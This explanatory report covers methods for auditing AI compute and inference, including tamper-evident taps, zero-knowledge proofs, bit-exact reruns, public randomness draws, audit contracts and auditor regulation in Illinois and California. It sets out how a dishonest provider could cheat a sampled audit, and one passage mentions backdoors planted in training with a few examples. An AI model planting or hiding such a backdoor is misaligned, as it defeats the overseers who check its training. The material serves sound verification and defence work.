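The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines several of these checks in a design for rival countries that don't trust each other's chips. It is a working draft, and the full system does not exist yet. An audit would run as follows:

1. Taps hash all the traffic that enters or leaves a group of servers and sign the hashes. The developer and the auditor both store them.
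2. The developer keeps the data behind the hashes and a list of the requests that they belong to.
3. The auditor picks hashes at random. The developer sends the matching data into an isolated room in its own data centre.
4. The room contains at least three sets of computers. The developer trusts one, the auditor another and a third party the last. Each set checks the data against the hashes, reruns the declared computation and tests whether it followed the rules.
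5. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short result leaves the room, and both sides see it.

Large AI chips are too complex for either country to be sure that they haven't been sabotaged. In each set, a small, simple computer therefore gives the chips the inputs to the computation, but not the output that the developer claimed. A compromised chip can't copy the claimed output, so it has to run the computation.

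If the developer can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the rerun gives a different output, the two sides investigate, because the reason may be a false declaration or a technical fault. They also investigate if the sets of computers produce different results, and in that case no result leaves the room. The countries have to agree on the investigation procedure in advance. Otherwise a cheat could blame every mismatch on a fault, or one country could treat every fault as a violation.

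Zero-knowledge proofs, the design's second option, would make the room unnecessary. That is attractive because the room holds model weights and customers' data next to programmable machines that the auditor controls, and a leak of even a few bits could matter. With proofs, none of the auditor's machines would handle either. The room is still the first option because proofs are less mature.

Because the auditor checks only a sample of requests, the computation needed for proofs is only part of the problem. At the speed of zkLLM, 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If all the proofs were valid, the auditor could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. A fleet of 200,000 GPUs could easily spare 100. A model 100 times larger would need about 1,000 GPUs for the same result, and FlashProve has since greatly reduced the computation that proofs need.

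Rounding is a harder problem, because the taps record exactly what left the building, and a proof about a whole-number copy of the model may not match that record. Nobody has shown how to reproduce a GPU's rounding inside a proof for a whole language model with a practical amount of computation. Most proof systems also reveal the model's design, such as its number of layers. The computers in the room can reproduce the rounding, keep the design secret and run any program, including another AI model that judges whether someone used the answers for a forbidden purpose.

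The ranking therefore seems reasonable for now, but it depends on physical security that neither option provides. Guards have to watch the taps, the room and the building. The design also assumes that the auditor knows about every data centre, since one that a country built in secret would have no taps.

### Why honest reruns differ

Recomputation works best if an honest rerun gives exactly the same numbers as the original, but on ordinary servers it often doesn't. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order in which numbers are added, and therefore how the results are rounded. So the same prompt can give slightly different numbers at different times, even on the same chip. The differences usually affect only the last digits, but they sometimes change the next token.

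An auditor can tolerate the differences, or the developer can use software that always adds in the same order, which may be slower. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found a third way, which is to record the conditions that determine the order. He tested unmodified versions of two common programs for running language models, vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers. Repeated runs gave identical results, down to the last bit, as long as five things stayed the same:

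- the model of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format used to serve them
- the way the developer divided the model among chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests in each batch

Only the last of these five conditions changes while a service is running, so the developer has to log just one extra whole number each time the model runs. Different chips of the same type also gave identical results. Some models with compressed whole-number weights were exceptions because their software added partial results in whatever order they finished. Logging the five conditions would not make such a run repeatable, but the developer can choose other software.

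The auditor doesn't need the same kind of chips that ran the model. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of several Nvidia GPUs. For one block of Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, it matched all 71 million intermediate values he compared. Checking 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each from a model with 100 billion active parameters would keep at least 30 server processors busy for a day, compared with about three without the extra work of imitating the GPU. Checking that many requests would give the auditor a 96% chance of finding misreporting that affected 0.1% of requests.

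With exact matching, rounding differences in the last digits can reveal that a developer secretly added requests to a batch or changed its software. This doesn't always work, because some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and for long prompts the batch size often made no difference. The imitation program also covers only dense models on Nvidia chips, and the tests did not cover training.

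### What deterministic execution costs

For developers that prefer to remove the differences, the slowdown depends on what has to stay the same. Cankaya reports that software from Thinking Machines Lab makes a model's output independent of the batch size but reduces throughput by about 20%. DeepSeek says its V4 model does the same with very little slowdown. If that holds for other models, the 20% loss reflects early software more than a basic limit.

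The training test by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues had a different aim, which was to make a training step give the same result when repeated on the same kind of machines. This slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2%. The slowdown also depends on the choice of software. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports that replacing the one unpredictable operation in a small medical model slowed training by about 1%, compared with 20–30% for the general setting that makes all operations deterministic.

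Getting the same result on different kinds of hardware is harder. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.61-billion-parameter language model so that anyone can repeat any training step on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and get the same bits. Their software adds numbers in one fixed order everywhere. Where the hardware differs, it limits every machine to what the least capable one can do. Apple's GPUs, for example, replace extremely small numbers with zero, so the software makes the other chips do the same.

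No single auditor could easily repeat the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues published the data, the code and a copy of the model every 100 steps, allowing many volunteers to check a few steps each. They argue that checks which tolerate small differences could miss a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that someone can plant with only a few training examples. Exact checks would catch it, but only if a volunteer repeats the step that introduced it. A company that wants to keep its data secret couldn't publish it, but could use the same software for reruns in an isolated room.

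### Proofs, secure hardware and recomputation compared

| | Cryptographic proof | Secure hardware with attestation | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About 72 times the GPU time of inference for FlashProve; thousands of times for fine-tuning steps | Low enough for commercial services | About the same as the original work for each item checked; at least ten times more on processors that imitate a GPU |
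| Secrecy | Hides the weights in systems designed for it, but usually reveals the model's design | Hides weights and prompts unless someone breaks into the chip | The computers that rerun the work see everything, so they need isolation |
| Trust required | The mathematics and the verifier software | The chip's maker, its keys and the chip's physical protection | Each side's own computers, and the guards around them |
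| What it checks | Usually a whole-number copy of the model | Which software and model the chip loaded | The original arithmetic, including rounding |
| Readiness in December 2026 | Prototypes for short texts; no large training runs | In commercial use for inference; unsuitable for the largest models or owners who attack their own chips | Exact reruns work for some open models; the isolated room is still a design |

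The best choice depends on who distrusts whom. A national regulator that trusts Nvidia can get useful evidence from attestation at little cost. Rival governments are unlikely to trust a chip made in the other's country, so recomputation on their own machines suits them better. Customers have no machines in the developer's building, so if they don't want to rely on a chip maker or an auditor, they need a proof they can check themselves.

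An auditor can also combine the methods, for example by requiring attestation from every machine, rerunning a random sample of the work and asking for proofs of disputed answers. But if the attested software and the proof are for different versions of the model, the developer also has to show how those versions are related.

None of these methods can find work on a chip that the auditor doesn't know about. The checks that could help are mostly less developed than the proofs. The tap has run only in simulation, and the supply-current monitor has monitored only one GPU. The simplest way to tie proofs to machines is a register of chips, and creating one is mainly a legal and political task.

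## How an audit runs from registration to sanction

An audit by random sampling depends on the order of its steps. Each step fixes something before one of the parties learns a fact that it could exploit. For a provider that answers customers' requests, the order is:

1. **Register.** The provider registers a commitment to its model and the exact claim it wants to support.
2. **Commit.** It adds a commitment to every request and answer to its log.
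3. **Close the log.** At the end of a set period, such as a day, it registers the log's Merkle root and the number of entries.
4. **Draw a seed.** A public source that neither side controls produces a random number.
5. **Select cases.** Anyone can calculate from the seed and the root which entries the auditor will check.
6. **Answer.** The provider supplies the evidence for these entries by a deadline.
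7. **Judge.** The auditor applies a test that both sides fixed at registration.
8. **Appeal.** Someone else reviews a disputed verdict.
9. **Sanction.** The provider pays a penalty if the verdict stands.

### What goes wrong in another order

The worst mistake is to reveal the seed before the log closes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 records are bad and the auditor checks 100. A fair sample would miss all 50 only 0.45% of the time. But if the sample depends on the seed alone, a provider that knows the seed can put the bad records in positions the auditor won't check.

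Making the sample depend on the root as well doesn't solve the problem. The provider can swap two harmless records, which changes the root and therefore the sample, and repeat this until the sample misses every bad record. This would take about 220 tries on average. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) reports that a laptop can commit to 100,000 records in 0.2 seconds. At that speed, the search would take less than a minute. The root, the seed and the sample would then all match, and the auditor would see only good records.

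Other changes in the order let the provider or the auditor cheat. A provider that registers its model after the sample is drawn can serve a cheaper model at night and register it only if the sample includes a night-time request. An auditor that sets the permitted rounding error after seeing the evidence can choose a limit that passes a provider it favors or fails a rival.

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for networks where strangers run models for one another. Each participant registers a hash of the model's parameters and pays a deposit. Anyone who leaves the network has to wait for a fixed period before withdrawing the deposit, so that open disputes can still lead to a penalty.

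### A draw that nobody controls

NoCherry, a protocol that Karamuk and colleagues published in November 2026, covers the steps from commitment to selection. They designed it for people who hold private data, such as secret test questions, and want to show outsiders a fair sample.

The seed comes from drand, a public *randomness beacon*. A network of organisations jointly produces a new random value every three seconds, and nobody can predict or choose the value unless enough of them collude. The protocol works as follows:

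1. The data holder hashes each item together with a random number, lists the hashes, adds the number of the current beacon round and signs the list.
2. It sends the list to several independent servers, which sign receipts with the time of arrival.
3. The beacon value from two rounds later determines the sample.
4. The data holder reveals the selected items, and anyone can check them against the list and recalculate the sample.

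A server rejects any list that arrives less than a second before the deciding value is due. The data holder therefore has between two and five seconds to reach all the servers.

The signed list has to name the round because servers receive it at slightly different times. If each server simply used the next value, two of them could select different samples, and the data holder could keep the better one. Karamuk and colleagues spread the arrival times at three servers over three seconds, and the servers disagreed in all 60 trials where the list didn't name a round. When the list did name one, all 807 accepted submissions used the same round.

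An outsider has to trust the servers' clocks, but only one of the required servers needs to be honest. The tests ran on local machines, and nobody has used the current version in production yet. As with other commitments, signing the list doesn't show that nothing was left out of it.

### Repeated hidden attempts

A data holder can register several versions of the same list and publish only the one with the best sample. If one item is bad and the auditor checks 10% of the items, a single attempt has a 10% chance of exposing it. If a data holder who is caught also loses the gain from cheating, the penalty has to be at least nine times that gain to make cheating unprofitable.

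With five hidden attempts, the auditor finds the bad item only if all five samples include it. The probability of that is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000, and the required penalty rises to 99,999 times the gain.

| Hidden attempts | Chance of detection | Required penalty, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 |
| 2 | 1% | 99 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 999 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99,999 |

Repeated attempts to hide bad items help less when there are many of them. With 1,000 items and a 10% sample, five attempts raise the chance of hiding ten bad items from 35% to 88%, but they raise the chance of hiding 50 only from 0.45% to 2.2%.

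NoCherry limits attempts by giving each list a name in advance. The name consists of the data holder's key, a label and a sequence number, and an honest server accepts only one list per name. The auditor requires receipts from all the chosen servers, so one honest server is enough to prevent a second complete set of receipts for the same name.

The data holder sees the sample as soon as the beacon publishes the value, so it could still abandon an unfavorable one by claiming that a server had failed and starting again under a new name. To prevent this, the auditor asks the servers directly which list they hold under the original name. If any server has a list signed by the data holder, the audit uses that list and the data holder can't start again. This rule is strict, because an honest data holder can fail the audit when a server really does fail.

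The rule works only if the data holder can't invent new names or keys. For a chat service, a regulator could accept one key per provider and name each log after its date. Each provider would then have only one valid log for 5 December, and a second one would be evidence of cheating.

### A missing item counts as a failure

Under NoCherry's rules, a selected item that the data holder doesn't reveal counts as failed. Suppose a sample of 100 contains three bad items. If the auditor ignored missing items, the data holder could withhold those three and pass with 97 out of 97. Under the rule, withholding a bad item is no better than revealing it. The rule also catches a data holder that commits to hashes that don't correspond to any data.

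*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, much as financial auditors do.

If the audit makes an exception for conversations that users have deleted, the user's signed deletion request also has to be in the log before the log closes. Otherwise, the provider could add requests after the sample is drawn to excuse every bad record in it.

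### Audit contracts

Even with a fair sample, the two sides can disagree about what counts as a wrong answer. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, October 2026) proposes settling this in advance with an *audit contract* for each model. Its Open Inference Market would let workers, the owners of ordinary graphics cards, sell answers from open models.

| The contract states | The dispute this prevents |
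|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Which model should have answered |
| Runtime (the software that runs the model) | Whether a software update explains a difference |
| Decoding settings | Whether the worker should have picked the top token or sampled |
| Permitted types of hardware | Whether rounding on another chip explains a difference |
| Comparison method | How large a difference counts as cheating |
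| How long to keep the evidence | Whether someone deleted it too early |
| Appeal steps | Who decides if the worker objects |

Before each job, the worker and the company that assigns the work agree on the terms, including which future beacon value determines whether an audit takes place. The beacon publishes that value only after the deadline for logging the signed receipt. The worker's pay is then held as a deposit for a period such as seven days. If an audit confirms cheating, the worker loses all the pay held at that point.

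Such contracts would also suit large providers. Most of the terms are technical facts that a provider already knows and can write down with almost no effort. The comparison method is the hard part, because it determines how often the auditor accuses an honest provider.

### False alarms and appeals

Suppose a check wrongly flags 0.1% of honest answers. In 3,000 audits of an honest provider, it produces three accusations on average, and there is a 95% chance of at least one. If the provider cheats on 0.1% of requests and the check catches 90% of the bad answers it examines, the 3,000 audits produce about 2.7 correct accusations and three false ones, so more than half of the accusations are wrong.

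The auditor could impose a penalty only when more than eight answers are flagged. An honest provider would then have a 0.4% chance of being penalised. But a provider that cheats on 0.1% of requests would exceed the limit only about 12% of the time, so making the check more accurate is better than raising the limit.

Lin and Zhang show that more audits or larger deposits can't make up for a check with too many false alarms. They assume that a worker could gain as much as the full payment for a job by cheating on it, so the average loss from cheating must be at least as large as the payment to deter it. Honest workers face the same audits and risk the same deposit, but lose it less often. If the check catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones, an honest worker loses on average at least 0.1/90 of the payment, or about 0.11%. If it flags 1% of honest answers, the loss is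 at least 1.1%, and workers who won't accept a loss above 1% would leave. Changing the audit rate wouldn't help, because it raises or lowers the losses of honest and dishonest workers together.

These rates are assumptions, and auditors have to measure the real ones. To be 95% confident that a check flags fewer than 0.1% of honest answers, an auditor needs to test about 3,000 honest answers with no false alarms. Lin and Zhang ran 16 repeatable requests on an existing network, BeeNet, and got identical text each time for each model, but they note that 16 requests are too few to estimate the rate.

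Wang and colleagues set their limits by measuring how rounding differs between machines. They ran the same 7-billion-parameter model on an Apple M4 and an Nvidia RTX 5090. Of the 3,584 internal values they compared, 1,240 matched exactly. When the Nvidia card ran a compressed version of the model, only 29 matched. That gap is wide enough to distinguish rounding differences from the use of the compressed version, but they tested only one model.

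The protocol allows one appeal. A provider that loses can ask for a second check by a larger, newly drawn group of verifiers. If the new group agrees with the provider, the provider's penalty is cancelled and the verifiers who voted against it pay instead. If not, the provider pays for the second check. This charge discourages pointless appeals, but the risk of a penalty may make verifiers reluctant to report a doubtful case, since only a vote against the provider can lead to an appeal.

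An appeal should use a different method from the first check. If an unusual prompt causes large rounding errors, a second group using the same software may make the same mistake. A proof or an exact rerun would be more useful.

### ZKMLOps

Companies also need software to organise all these steps. *Show Me You Comply… Without Showing Me Anything* presents ZKMLOps, a framework for running zero-knowledge audits in a repeatable way. Before an audit, the company's engineers write a short specification that gives the purpose of the audit, the model, the proof system and the weaknesses they have accepted. An audit can concern any of four stages in a model's life:

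- data collection and preparation
- training and the tests that follow it
- answering requests
- monitoring the model in use

Each audit then has four steps: setup, key exchange, proof and verification. The software checks that the files from one step exist before it starts the next. In the paper's example, a bank shows an auditor that its approved model calculated a credit score from approved data.

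In tests that covered only the answering stage, organising the steps added about half a second per audit, and this did not grow with the size of the model. It made up 29% to 38% of the total time for two small models, whose proofs took less than a second, but only about 6% for image classifiers with up to 3.5 million parameters, where a proof took almost eight seconds.

The paper concludes that full zero-knowledge proofs suit *audits on demand*, in which the auditor asks about a particular answer. The auditor doesn't have to trust a chip maker or be online while the provider makes the proof, and can check it months later. The paper recommends sampling for a continuous stream of requests, and secure hardware where the auditor is willing to trust the chip maker. The figures for secure hardware and multi-party computation come from other papers and machines, so they support only a rough ranking.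 Still, the conclusion fits the procedure described here, in which the provider commits to every request and proves only those selected in the draw or challenged in a complaint.

The specification also makes engineers think about how long a proof has to last. In the bank example, a large quantum computer could break the proof system, but the bank accepts this risk because it expects the proof to matter for only five to ten years.

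### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028. The developer chooses the auditor, but Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that the auditor must have expertise in the safety of models like the developer's and no financial conflicts of interest.

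California signed two laws on auditors in September 2026. One creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems (StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026)). The other, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises, requires a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell the audits it covers. They may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and the state can remove them for violations.

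Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor's pay should never depend on the result, but that this isn't enough, because an auditor who hopes to be rehired still has a reason to please the company. They point out that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, and they call for other ways to pay auditors. They also recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, and that a supervisory body check the auditors' work, as one does for the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

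Auditors in other fields often have to keep any one client below 10% or 15% of their income. This would be difficult in AI, which has only a few leading developers. A regulator could instead collect a fee from every developer and assign auditors from a register, perhaps by the same kind of public draw that selects the requests.

A public seed reduces the damage a friendly auditor can do, because anyone can check that the auditor looked at the right cases. The auditor still influences which claim the provider has to support, how much rounding is acceptable and which excuses are accepted.

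### Who checks the circuit and the verifier software

A proof shows only that the equations in its *circuit*, which describe the computation, are satisfied. If an engineer forgets one equation, such as the one that limits the remainder after rounding, a dishonest provider may be able to prove false answers. ZKMLOps treats the proof software as trusted, so someone else has to check it.

The provider shouldn't be the only one to test the circuit and verifier. An auditor can build the circuit from its source code and check that its hash matches the registered one. It can also try to prove statements it knows are false, and run a second verifier written by another team. Karamuk and colleagues did a similar check on NoCherry, whose main calculations matched those of an independent implementation. The circuit's source code may reveal a closed model's design, so the auditor would need to read it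 under a confidentiality agreement.

The register should record which version of the verifier accepted each proof. If someone later finds a bug in that version, every proof it accepted becomes doubtful. The provider can prove those answers again only if it still has the text and the weights.

### How to register model updates

ZKMLOps combines the circuit, the weights and the tables for the non-linear steps into one hash. Changing any of them produces a new hash, so the company can't use its old proofs to support claims about the new version.

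Brundage and colleagues propose a similar rule for whole audits. A certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and would lapse or need review after an important change. They note that experts haven't agreed on which changes count as important.

A regulator can have software register every version automatically before its first answer, and have a person decide separately whether the old test results still apply. Each log entry can include the registration number. The registered settings should include the provider's hidden instructions and safety filters, since these can change the answers even if the weights stay the same.

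### A worked specification

The following example specification is for a hypothetical provider with a closed model and a million requests a day. The provider serves a version of its model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, so honest answers match their proofs exactly. The example assumes a proof system that hides the weights, covers whole answers and takes 72 times as much compute as inference. No system available in December 2026 does all of this for long texts.

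| Term | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Every logged answer is what the registered model gives for the logged prompt and settings | The provider can prove it one answer at a time |
| Log | A new root every five minutes; the log closes at midnight under that day's name | Little time to rewrite entries, and only one attempt a day |
| Seed | The beacon value published ten minutes after the log closes | Enough time to reach every server |
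| Audit rate | 100 requests a day, or 0.01% | A 95% chance of finding violations on 0.1% of requests within a month, for 0.7% more computing |
| Deadline | Seven days | At FlashProve's speed, 100 proofs take about 15 minutes on one H100; the rest is for repairs |
| Follow-up | If any case fails, 10,000 more requests from the same day, with a new seed and another seven days | Separates a damaged record from systematic cheating |
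| Retention of text | 30 days, or until the end of any dispute | Covers both seven-day deadlines and the auditor's work between them |
| Retention of weights and software | 200 days after the model's last answer | Six months for complaints, seven days to respond and some time to spare |
| Appeal | Within 14 days, to a second auditor who reruns the disputed cases | A rerun doesn't repeat an error in the proof software |
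| Penalty | €1 million if five or more cases fail in the follow-up | More than three times what the provider could save in a month |

The follow-up protects honest providers. If a storage fault makes one record in 10,000 unreadable, the daily audits would find one about every three months, and the follow-up would find one more on average. An honest provider has only a 0.4% chance of reaching five failures in the follow-up, so it would be wrongly penalized about once in 75 years, even without an appeal. A provider that cheats on 0.1% of requests would have about 11 failures and would stay below five only 1.5% of the time.

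The penalty is based on the assumption that a cheaper model saves one cent per request. Even if the provider used that model for every request, it would save €300,000 a month. A €1 million fine is also close to Illinois's maximum for a first violation, which is $1 million according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

This penalty would not deter a provider from falsifying one very valuable answer, which the daily sample would almost certainly miss. The specification therefore gives every customer a receipt with the random number and Merkle path for their request. For six months, a customer who has kept the text can demand a proof of that answer, and the provider has seven days to produce it.
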